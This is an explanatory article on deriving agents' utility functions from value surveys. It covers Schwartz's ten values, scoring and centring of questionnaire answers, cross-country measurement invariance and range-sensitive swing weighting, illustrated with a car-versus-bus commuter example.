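# Turning Survey Data on Values, Norms and Beliefs into Utility Functions for Agents

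## Values, norms and beliefs, and the utility functions built from them

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Researchers in computer science and the social sciences try to write such functions from surveys of what people consider important, which rules they follow and what they believe to be true. They then give the function to an agent, a program that chooses among actions. An agent may be one of many simple simulated people in a model of a city or an energy market, or an AI system that advises people or acts for them.

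Most of the conversion from survey answers to utility functions requires judgement. If a respondent ticks a box to say that security matters a great deal to her, the modeller has to decide what number to assign to that answer, what to multiply by that number, and what to weigh the result against.

### Three things that enter a choice

A value is something a person holds important across many situations, such as security or fairness. Scholars disagree about what kind of thing a value is. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) compares ten definitions, which describe values as conceptions, beliefs, principles and convictions. The definitions agree much more on what values do, which is to guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable. For modelling, how broadly a value applies matters more than what kind of thing it is. Honesty may matter to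 someone at work, in sport and among friends, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. The psychologist Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values underlies much of the survey work, distinguishes values from norms and attitudes in this way in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023).

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group follow, or expect one another to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from the ban on theft to rules about how close one may stand to someone in conversation. Norms don't have to be written down to work. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026) treats values as intrinsic motivators and norms as extrinsic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes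 the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a norm holds when people prefer to conform if others do, and believe that others will.

A belief is what a person takes to be true, including what an action will lead to and what other people will do. The term can be confusing because Schwartz and other psychologists also describe values as beliefs about which goals are desirable. A modeller has good reason to keep the two apart, because new evidence about bus accidents can correct a belief about buses but doesn't determine how much anyone should care about safety.

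A commuter chooses each morning between her car and the bus. She values safety and low cost, and she judges how well each option serves these values from her beliefs about how often buses crash and how much a month of parking costs. Her office also has a norm of leaving the few parking spaces to colleagues who have children to drop off. She may not care about the norm and still take the bus, because everyone else follows it and would notice if she didn't. If she came to believe that half the office ignored the norm, it might stop influencing her, even though her values hadn't changed. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, uses driving to illustrate a similar conflict, between enjoying the drive and financial stability.

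### The weighted sum

A utility function represents the commuter's values with two kinds of number. A value weight is how much one value matters relative to the others, and a promotion score is how far an option serves a given value. The two are kept separate because people can agree on the facts and still choose differently. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives the example of a challenging job offer, which attracts someone who values stimulation but looks threatening to someone who values security. He adds that even two people who see the same opportunities and constraints in a job will weigh them differently.

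The basic formula multiplies each weight by the matching score and adds up the results:

utility of an option = sum over values of (value weight × promotion score)

The utility of option a is U(a) = Σ w(v) · s(v, a), where v runs over the values, w(v) is the weight of value v and s(v, a) is the score of option a on that value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for AI agents. Its weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one value's weight can rise only if another's falls. When an agent acts over many steps, its total utility is the sum of the weighted sums from each step.

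Suppose the commuter gives safety a weight of 0.6 and low cost a weight of 0.4. She thinks the car is safer and the bus is much cheaper. The numbers are invented, and the safety scores are based on her opinion of buses, which may be wrong.

| | Safety score | Low-cost score | Utility, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Utility, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Bus | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

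The car scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 and the bus scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so she takes the bus. A neighbour who rates both vehicles as she does, but gives safety a weight of 0.9 and low cost a weight of 0.1, drives because the car scores 0.75 and the bus 0.63. With these ratings, a person drives if the weight on safety is above 0.75 and takes the bus if it is below. An error of a few hundredths in estimating the weights from a survey therefore matters mainly for people near 0.75, because it can change their predicted choice.

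Beliefs can also change the choice. If the neighbour reads that buses are about as safe as cars, and the bus's safety score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the bus's total becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. The bus now beats the car with no change in the weights. The formula does not yet include the office parking rule. A modeller might subtract a penalty from the car's total or remove the car from the options.

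Promotion scores are often the harder half of the formula, because fairness in the abstract has no score. Osman and d'Inverno describe an online community for mutual aid in which fairness meant that members ask for no more help than they volunteer, which a program can count. A second community, whose volunteers support older people, could not use that measure because the older people ask for help and seldom volunteer. Fairness there had to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

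Researchers also use different scales to score actions against values. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) uses scores from −1 to 1 in one of its models, so that an action can work against a value as well as for it. At a Western funeral, black clothes score above zero on respect and colourful clothes score below. In many Asian cultures white is the respectful colour, so the same clothes can score differently on respect there. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) scores both doing an action and not doing it. In a traffic accident, helping scores 1 on benevolence and failing to help scores −1.

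A value system consists of a person's weights (or ranking of values) and the promotion scores. Some authors use the term for the priorities alone, which can hide the mistake of assuming that people with the same priorities want the same things. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun for self-defence. Two such people could have identical weights and want opposite laws. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people within one society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in their weights. That assumption seems reasonable for medicine, their example, but doubtful for guns.

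The formula has some support from psychology. Schwartz holds that a value contributes to an action according to its relevance to the action and its importance to the person, but he does not say that the two multiply. Modellers chose multiplication, which is natural because a value then has no effect when it has no importance to the person or when the option does not affect it.

Adding across values is a stronger assumption. In one of Schwartz's experiments, 90 people in Israel divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice, compared with 35% to 43% in each of the other three groups (high on both, low on both, and high on power but low on benevolence). People clearly trade values off against each other, but under a plain weighted sum, those who were high on both values or low on both should have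 cooperated at a rate somewhere in between. Instead, they cooperated about as rarely as those who rated power high and benevolence low. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence against the weighted sum, but it helps explain why some modellers use other rules.

### Order and distance

Economists distinguish ordinal from cardinal utility. Ordinal utility records only the order of preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences as well as 100, 7 and 1. In cardinal utility, the size of the differences also matters, so a gap twice as large represents a preference twice as strong. Similarly, a temperature rise of ten degrees Celsius is twice a rise of five, and this ratio stays the same if we move the zero or change the size of the degree.

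The weighted sum requires cardinal weights and scores. If the commuter says only that safety matters more to her than cost, that the car is safer and that the bus is cheaper, both pairs of weights in the table fit her statement but lead to opposite choices. The scores raise the same problem. If her weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 but the safety scores change to 1.0 for the car and 0.2 for the bus, every ranking stays the same, yet the car now wins by 0.72 to 0.48.

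The formula compares the sizes of the differences between options on each value. In the original example, the car leads by 0.2 on safety, which counts for 0.12 after weighting, and the bus leads by 0.6 on cost, which counts for 0.24. A ranking doesn't show how large these differences are, so it is enough only when one option is at least as good as the other on every value.

The scores for different values must also share a common scale, or the weights must correct for differences in scale. Adding the same amount to both safety scores does not change the ranking, since both totals rise equally. Tripling both safety scores without changing the weights, however, gives the car the higher total, 1.56 to 1.44. A weight of 0.6 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores it multiplies. A researcher who asks how important safety is without saying how much safety is at stake has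 not obtained such a weight.

Much of the literature works with rankings. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) finds that some researchers assign numerical weights to values, while others only rank them. Lera-Leri and colleagues say rankings are popular because they require few assumptions. For data from the European Values Study, a large survey programme, they instead use graded preferences, where 0.5 means indifference and 0.75 a clear preference.

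A number between 0 and 1 is not necessarily cardinal in the required sense. For Switzerland, the preference for religiosity over permissiveness (tolerance on matters such as divorce) was set at 0.32 because 32% of respondents there counted religion as important in their lives. This figure measures how many people care about religion, but not how strongly any of them care.

For the total itself, a ranking can be enough. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept a function as representing a person if it ranks possible behaviours as the person would. That is sufficient for an agent that simply picks the behaviour with the highest total. The sizes of the gaps between totals matter too once the modeller brings in probabilities or adds one person's utility to another's.

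### What the functions are for

One use is to imitate people in agent-based models, where many agents interact and the researcher observes the overall outcome, for instance in a pandemic or a shift to new sources of energy. *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems* (Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues, 2024) reports that psychological theories of value are the most popular among modellers because so much data supports them. Models with explicit values are still uncommon.

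Another use is to advise on public decisions. Abia Alonso and colleagues consider participatory budgets, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend public money. There were more than 10,000 such processes worldwide in 2021. Turnout tends to be low, even in Paris, which has one of the most successful processes. In 2023, 137,622 people voted there, about 6.5% of residents. Studies have found that low participation skews the results towards wealthier citizens. A value system estimated for the whole city could partly offset this.

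The remaining use is to guide AI systems. Osman and d'Inverno work with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on AI that gives feedback on how well medical decisions fit four values: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice.

The standard of success differs among these uses. A simulation has to be accurate, so if real commuters neglect a rare danger, simulated commuters should neglect it too. Public advice and AI guidance need justification as well as accuracy. A transport authority that built the same neglect into its plans would need to give the public a reason, and so would the maker of an AI assistant that based its guidance on it. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) describes part of this justification: the people concerned must consent to having their values inferred and must have a way to dispute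 the result.

### The order of the work

Liscio and colleagues use the term "value inference" for the process of deriving a shared value system from many people, and divide it into three steps. Identification determines which values are relevant to the decision. In traffic planning, for example, security is relevant but tradition is not. Estimation works out each person's value system, and aggregation combines these into one for the group.

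For example, in a case that Lera-Leri and colleagues analyse, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six energy policies in 2020 and wrote down their reasons. The organisers identified five values in those reasons, including cost-effectiveness, the preservation of nature and landscape, and self-determination. Researchers then used each participant's points and reasons to estimate which values that participant ranked above others. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined these individual estimates into a consensus.

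In practice, the results of one step can require researchers to revisit another. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose estimated value system differs sharply from her society's in a consultation on COVID-19 rules. The list of values may omit something she cares about, or the researchers may have misread her behaviour. Amber may also dispute that she differs from the rest, in which case the researchers need to re-examine the aggregation.

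Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the scheme also does not cover learning how much each action promotes each value, so the promotion scores must come from another source. The scheme has no separate step for norms or factual beliefs either.

Liscio and colleagues are wary of estimating values from questionnaires. They argue that people asked directly about their values tend to give incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what they do in real life. They prefer to infer values from people's actions together with the reasons people give for them. Their objection applies most strongly to abstract questions about values. The survey in Súdwest-Fryslân instead required residents to divide a fixed number of points among policies their own municipality might adopt.

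## How value surveys are scored

Most value surveys ask people about their values directly, though Liscio and colleagues raise doubts about such questions. People answer by ticking boxes. Converting their answers into a score for each value takes only simple arithmetic, but every step assumes something about how people answer.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived his ten basic values from three requirements that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of the group.

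| Value | What it aims at | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
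| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint, so as not to upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows well | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

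The values form a circle, so universalism in the last row is also next to self-direction in the first. Actions that serve one value tend to serve its neighbours too. For example, seeking success often also brings authority, so it serves both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person who spends all their time getting ahead has none left to help a friend in need. Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 countries.

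The circle also predicts how values correlate with other variables, such as age or religion. The correlation should be highest for one value and fall steadily in both directions around the circle. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey scales, checked this with 54,673 respondents to the 2012 European Social Survey. Tradition had the highest correlation with age (0.32) and stimulation the lowest (−0.32), and the other values followed the expected order almost exactly.

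People who rate one value highly do not necessarily rate the opposing value low. Among the German respondents, power and universalism correlated at only −0.20, and achievement and benevolence at +0.28. In *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) gave simulated bargainers weights on wealth and fairness that were, for practical reasons, perfectly opposed, so any rise in one lowered the other by the same amount. The German figures suggest a much looser link between the broader values to which wealth and fairness belong.

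In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many values as they find useful. He now divides it into 19 values as well as ten, and the finer division separates, for example, personal safety from the safety of society. The modeller therefore has some choice in how many value weights to give an agent.

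### What respondents see

In Schwartz's older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate how important each of more than 50 abstract terms, such as "social justice", is as a guiding principle in their lives. People with little schooling found this difficult. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people instead. The European Social Survey used a version with 21 portraits, one of which describes a person who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents rate how much this person is like them by choosing one of six answers. These start with "very much like me" and "like me", go down through "somewhat like me" and then "a little like me", and end with "not like me" and "not like me at all".

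The question is worded to ask how similar the portrait is to the respondent because this keeps her attention on the goal the portrait describes. If she were asked how similar she is to the portrait, she might think of everything else about herself that it leaves out.

*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20-item version that replaced the 21 portraits in the survey's 2025–26 round. Each new item describes "this person", usually in one sentence, whereas the old portraits had two sentences and came in male and female versions. The researchers tested the new items on 21 people in Germany. Some refugees from Ukraine asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were at the time of the test, so the researchers added "now" to the introduction. Scores from the two versions are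 not directly comparable, so a modeller who joins them into one series could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in values.

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study are broader in scope. The World Values Survey has questioned over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. The European Values Study also began in 1981 and is repeated every nine years, with questions on family, work, religion, politics and other areas of life, according to its *About EVS*. The two surveys share a core of questions, such as how important religion is in respondents' lives, whether divorce can be justified, and whether most people can be trusted. Only the religion question comes close to measuring a value in Schwartz's sense. The divorce question measures an attitude and the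 trust question a belief, so a modeller has to sort the questions by type before scoring them.

The World Values Survey has also included ten shortened portraits, one for each of Schwartz's values. In *Constraints and Opportunities of 10 Schwartz Value Items in World Values Survey*, Rudnev (2011) counted only about ten publications that used them, even though the data are free. Rudnev found this suspicious and asked whether such a short list works.

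A better-known question, from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, asks respondents to choose the most important goals for their country from four: keeping order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Those who choose order and prices count as materialists, and those who choose the other two as postmaterialists. Schwartz objects that the answers depend on current events. When researchers replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with one of creating jobs, they found more materialists when unemployment was high. In Israel, the people most in favor of giving citizens more say were those who valued tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz suspects this was because the government at the time was ignoring them.

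### From ticks to scores

The European Social Survey codes "very much like me" as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6, so a low number means the value is important to the respondent. The researcher first reverses the codes by subtracting each from 7, then averages the answers that belong to the same value. In the 21-item version, universalism has three items and every other value has two.

Suppose a respondent ticks "very much like me" for a person who avoids danger and "like me" for a person who wants a strong state to protect its citizens. Reversing the codes turns her 1 and 2 into 6 and 5, which average to a raw security score of 5.5. The last step is to subtract the average of all 21 of her reversed answers. If that average is 4.3, her centred score is +1.2, which means security matters more to her than the average portrait does.

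Averaging the answers to the portraits for one value treats them as measures of the same thing, but people's answers often differ between portraits. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well such answers agree, normally runs from 0 to 1. GESIS reports alphas from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72 for achievement across all 29 countries. In Denmark, the alpha for tradition is 0.15. Schwartz expected low figures because he chose portraits that cover different sides of a value. For example, one tradition portrait is about modesty and the other is about religious and family customs.

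That defence is fair for research on thousands of people, where random errors largely cancel out. It is less helpful for building an agent to act for a single respondent, whose tradition score may combine two barely related answers.

### Subtracting the respondent's own mean

People tend to say that nearly everything matters to them. In the GESIS figures, 19 of the 21 portraits have an average above 3.5, the middle of the scale. The two exceptions are the portrait of a person who wants riches and the portrait of a person who wants adventure. Respondents also differ in how they use the scale, and centring is meant to remove this difference.

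If one person rates security, benevolence and power 6, 5 and 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2, their means are 5 and 3, and both have centred scores of +1, 0 and −1. Centring treats the two-point gap between them as a difference in how they use the rating scale. If the first person actually cares more about all three values, centring removes that difference from the data.

The loss is harmless if an agent needs only the order of her values. It could matter if the agent has to weigh them against something outside the list, such as money, because the second person might give up any of the three for a smaller sum. Turning scores into value weights is a separate step, and the weights will also lack any information that centring removed from the scores.

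Schwartz defends centring by arguing that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the others. The other reason for centring is that people have different habits of answering, called response styles. Some agree with whatever they read, some prefer the ends of the scale and some prefer the middle.

Centring adjusts only for a person's average answer. Someone who answers 6, 4 and 2 gets centred scores of +2, 0 and −2. He may separate his values more sharply than the other two people do, or he may tend to choose answers near the ends of the scale. Dividing each person's centred scores by the spread of their answers would give all three people the same scores. Schwartz prefers not to do this because it magnifies errors in individual answers, and because he thinks differences in spread reflect real differences in how sharply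 people separate their values.

People may also answer to make themselves look good. Schwartz cites evidence from Finland and Israel that people who tend to do this do not rate values as more important than other people do.

Borg and Bardi argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (2016) that a person's mean rating can itself carry information. In the 2012 European Social Survey, people with higher mean ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). Borg and Bardi suggest that such people are more guided by values in general. A habit of agreeing could produce part of this result, because the question about feeling positive also asked people to agree or disagree. The correlation was lower (0.14) for health, which respondents rated from very bad to very good.

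Centring can reverse a finding. Raw security scores rise slightly with a sense of direction (0.07), while centred scores fall (−0.08). Both figures are correct, but the centred score measures how important security is to a person relative to her other values.

Centred scores also depend on one another, since one can rise only if others fall. *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles* warns that centring may remove real content, and cites a rule of thumb that centred scores suit questionnaires with more than ten constructs that correlate below 0.30. Schwartz's values are a borderline case, because there are exactly ten and Borg and Bardi put the average correlation between them in the survey at 0.27.

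In *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, Rudnev (2021) simulated survey answers from known values. Centring usually gave more accurate scores when something other than values pushed all of a person's answers up or down together, but not when the values themselves all rose and fell together. He concluded that scores can be biased with or without centring, and that no general advice is possible. A modeller can at least run the model with both centred and uncentred scores and distrust any result that appears with only one of them.

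### Ratings, rankings, best-worst choices and points

Ratings are quick, and only they, among these formats, record how much a person cares about values overall. But they don't force a choice, so a respondent can tick "very much like me" for both wealth and equality without revealing which she would give up.

Ranking forces respondents to choose between values. The psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to put 18 values in order, and then another 18. Someone who tends to agree with everything can't rank every value first. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the values are, and it makes respondents invent differences between values they consider equal. It is also hard work, since 18 values form 153 pairs. The Schwartz Value Survey is a compromise in which respondents pick their most and least important values from a list, then rate the others against these two.

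Best-worst questions split the ranking into small sets. The respondent sees perhaps four values and picks the most and the least important. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all but the pair she did not pick. After several sets, the researcher can subtract the number of times she called a value least important from the number of times she called it most important. This score does not depend on how each person interprets "somewhat", but it needs many sets to be precise for one person, and it does not show how much she cares about the values overall.

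Asking respondents to divide points among values gives more information about the values' relative importance. If a respondent gives 60 of 100 points to security and 20 to tradition, she has stated a ratio of three to one. The energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân used this format for policies. Because everyone has the same 100 points, however, the scores again don't show how much a respondent cares about the items overall. The result also depends on the list, since any points given to an added seventh policy must come from the other six. Some people will also use round numbers because they are easier to add up.

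Researchers cannot tell from any of the three alternatives to rating whether the person who answered 6, 5 and 4 cares more than the one who answered 4, 3 and 2, because none of them records the difference in level.

### The spacing of the answers

Averaging also assumes that the steps between answers are equal, but the codes only rank the answers by importance. On a scale coded 1 to 5, the move from 1 to 2 must add as much importance as the move from 4 to 5.

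Schwartz's six answers make it doubtful that the steps between answers are equal. Four describe degrees of likeness and only two describe unlikeness. He included more positive answers because respondents in pretests used that side more often and he wanted finer distinctions there. The step from "a little like me" to "not like me" crosses from likeness to unlikeness, so it may well be larger than the step from "like me" to "somewhat like me".

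Suppose someone answers 6 and 2 on the two security portraits and 4, 4 and 3 on the three for universalism. If the steps between answers are equal, security averages 4.0 and universalism 3.67, so security ranks higher. But if the step between "a little like me" and "not like me" is twice as large as the others, the six answers should be scored 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0. Security then averages 3.5 while universalism stays at 3.67, so universalism ranks higher.

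Unequal steps between answer options can change the order of two averages, though not of two single answers, and centring adds another average. They also distort the size of differences, which a weighted sum relies on. Statistical models can estimate the spacing from the data, but they need an assumption about how the strength of the value is distributed in the population, usually that it follows a bell curve. A simpler check is to recode the answers with several plausible spacings and see which respondents' choices change.

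### Comparing countries

A survey in 29 countries also has to ask whether the same answer means the same thing in each of them. Researchers call this measurement invariance. They usually test it with a model in which each answer depends on how strongly the person holds the value:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

The loading shows how much the answer rises as the value gets stronger. The intercept is the answer's starting level, which can differ between countries for reasons unrelated to the value. For example, people in two countries may care equally about tradition, but good manners in one may require them to call themselves modest. If this adds 0.8 to that country's modesty item, its tradition score rises by 0.4, because the score averages two items. Centring removes only about 0.04 of this error, because the extra 0.8 raises the average of all 21 items by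 only that much.

The test has three stages. Configural invariance requires the same items to group into the same values everywhere, metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. At each stage, the researcher checks how much worse the model fits. GESIS used the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and a drop of more than 0.010 counts as failure. The index fell from 0.892 to 0.887 with equal loadings, which passes, and then to 0.804 with equal intercepts, which fails. GESIS concludes that researchers can compare average scores within a country but not between countries.

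Even the first stage is unreliable. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, earlier studies of the same survey could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some adjacent values on the circle. Those studies also found equal loadings but not equal intercepts.

Newer questionnaires do better, and GESIS recommends Schwartz's revised 57-item version for comparisons between countries. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers of 9,590 people in China to this version reproduced all 19 values in the theory and their circular arrangement. This supports the theory's structure in China, but doesn't show that Chinese averages can be compared with those of other countries.

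The European Social Survey's new 20-item scale is much shorter, and Sommer and colleagues postponed testing it for invariance until the data came in. Those tests will be limited because 18 of the 19 values have only one item each, and with one item researchers can't tell whether a difference between countries comes from the value or from the wording.

Some researchers think the standard is too strict. The political scientist Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart on the World Values Survey, defends an index of "self-expression values" that fails these tests. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that when he and a colleague tried to fit the usual model to this index, answers differed so much between countries that the calculation never reached a solution. Welzel argues in a reply, which Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*,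 that an index can be valid if it is strongly linked to the things it ought to predict, even when its items don't correlate with each other in the same way in every country.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) add in *Non-invariance?* that much of the failure has an arithmetic cause. If almost everyone in a country ticks the top box, the answers hardly vary and so can't correlate strongly with one another. The test then shows a difference between countries even if people everywhere understand the questions the same way.

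Two replies dispute this. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) objects to treating a value score as just the sum of its parts, like a price index, whose components need not move together. On the usual view, a value is something in the person that causes the answers, so the answers should move together. The paper argues that the alternative has too little theory behind it. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* accepts that narrow use of the tests can mislead, but uses simulations and World Values Survey data to show that biased scores can still have the expected correlations. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert still defend the arithmetic in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) and offer a mathematical proof.

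Even if Welzel and colleagues are right about why the tests fail, country averages remain hard to compare. When most people in a country give the highest possible answer, their scores can't go any higher, so the country's average understates how far it is from the others. Strong correlations also don't show that the scores are accurate enough to build agents from. If every score in one country is 0.4 too high, the correlations within that country don't change, but every agent built from those scores starts with the same error.

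Approximate invariance, which lets loadings and intercepts differ slightly between countries, is a more promising compromise. Requiring exact equality seems too strict, since an error of 0.02 in an intercept will seldom change what an agent does, but researchers still have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. A model of a single country avoids most of these problems, as long as groups within it, such as migrants who answer in translation, understand the questions in the same way.

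## From stated importance to value weights

A score for security shows how important a respondent says security is, but a utility function must specify how much of something else she would give up for it. Suppose the commuter who chooses between her car and the bus fills in a questionnaire. She ticks "very much like me" for a person who avoids danger and "somewhat like me" for a person who is careful with money. After reversal, these answers are coded 6 and 4. Dividing each code by their sum gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weights with which she chooses the bus.

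The weights this division produces depend on where the scale starts. Coding the six answers from 5 to 0 instead of 6 to 1 would leave the centred scores unchanged, but the commuter's weights would become 0.625 and 0.375. For a man who answers 6 and 2, the weight on safety would rise from 0.75 to 0.83. If he scores the two vehicles as she does, he is indifferent between them at a weight of 0.75, so the change in coding alone would make him drive. Centred scores need a further adjustment before they can serve as weights, because some are negative, and a negative weight on low cost would make an agent prefer the more expensive option.

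### A weight is a rate of exchange

Suppose one unit on the low-cost scale stands for €300 a month. With weights of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on low cost, a unit of safety is worth 1.5 units of low cost, or €450 a month. The car scores 0.2 higher than the bus on safety, which is worth €90 a month to the commuter. But the car costs €180 a month more, so she takes the bus.

Analysts often rescale the scores for each value so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, the commuter's choice changes:

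| | Safety, original | Low cost, original | Utility | Safety, rescaled | Low cost, rescaled | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bus | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

She now drives, although neither the vehicles nor her answers have changed. Rescaling increased the car's small safety advantage to a full unit, so under the same weights that advantage is now worth €270 a month instead of €90.

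To keep the commuter's original preferences, the analyst has to multiply each weight by the range of that attribute's original scores. Safety gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and low cost gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Dividing both by their sum gives weights of 0.33 and 0.67, and the bus again scores higher. Safety now has half the weight of cost. This is consistent with the commuter's statement that safety is more important, because she was talking about safety in general and the weight concerns the small difference in safety between these two vehicles.

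The range also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the analyst adds a bicycle that scores 0.2 on safety and 1.0 on low cost, then rescales again with weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for low cost. The bus now scores 0.74, the car 0.60 and the bicycle 0.40. Adding an option that the commuter would never choose has changed her top choice from the car back to the bus.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives a more extreme case. A buyer compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. She gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, is no better than either of the others on anything except price. But rescaling stretches the $200 difference across the whole price scale, so the Cavalier wins easily. If the buyer adjusts her weights fully to the ranges,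 the weight on price falls from 0.7 to 0.18 and the most expensive car wins.

### Asking about the swing

Swing weighting deals with this by including the range in the question. The analyst asks the commuter to imagine a journey as risky as the bus and as expensive as the car, and then asks whether, if she could improve only one, she would raise safety to the car's level or cut the cost to the bus's. She chooses the cost, and the analyst gives that improvement 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points the improvement in safety deserves. If she says 50, the weights are 100/150 and 50/150, or 0.67 for low cost and 0.33 for safety. These are the weights that led her to choose the bus after rescaling. In trade-off weighting, a related method, the analyst asks how much extra cost she would accept for the greater safety.

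Researchers have tested these methods by changing the range and checking whether people change their weights in proportion. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) found that people who rated importance directly ignored the range. People who answered swing or trade-off questions took it into account, but less than they should have. Monat compares such results on an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. Fischer's experiments give 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs.

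Most other experiments found even less adjustment. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two methods and found too little adjustment with both. Monat puts the average adjustment at 0.34. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weigh the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, and the range made almost no difference to the weights. Levin, Kim and Corry had students judge other students on their midterm and final exam results, and the weights on the two exams stayed the same when the range of marks changed.

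Beattie and Baron found no adjustment in five of their six experiments, but substantial adjustment in the sixth, which used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that respondents could not connect with anything they knew. People seem to bring their own idea of a normal range to familiar things such as rent or safety, and to consider the range they are shown only when they have no such idea. A respondent who calls safety very important may therefore have a definite range in mind, but the researcher doesn't know what it is.

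Monat proposes to work with this habit. The decision-maker first says which prices would deserve a 0 and a 10, regardless of what is on sale, and then gives ordinary importance weights. For a television, she might choose $6,000 and $4,000. Sets that cost $5,200 and $5,050 then score 4.0 and 4.75 instead of 0 and 10. This keeps small differences from looking large, but only if the endpoints she states are the ones she had in mind when she judged importance. That condition may not hold, since Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the others.

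It is safer to fix the scale's endpoints in advance and then ask swing questions about moves between them. If the endpoints are $6,000 and $4,000, a swing from one to the other matches the scale exactly. Monat's objection that this method corrects for the range twice would hold if the swings ran between the options on sale instead.

Even careful questions leave some bias in the weights. Fischer found that trade-off questions put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods did. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, study the opposite tendency, which is to give different attributes the same weight. Equal weights on the commuter's rescaled scores would leave the car and the bus tied.

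Monat accepts that adjusting the weights too little often leaves the final choice unchanged. It does the most harm when the options are close together on a heavily weighted value. In the three-car example, weights with an index of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting in Fischer's experiments, still give price a weight of 0.507. The Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 points to 4.94.

General value surveys can't supply swing weights, because their questions aren't about particular options. A modeller who has only such data can choose endpoints for each scale before looking at the options, treat the ratings as weights on those scales, and check whether the agents' choices stay the same with other reasonable endpoints. If the modeller can still add questions to the survey, a few swing questions about the decision at hand would be more useful than another set of portraits.

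### Making abstract values concrete

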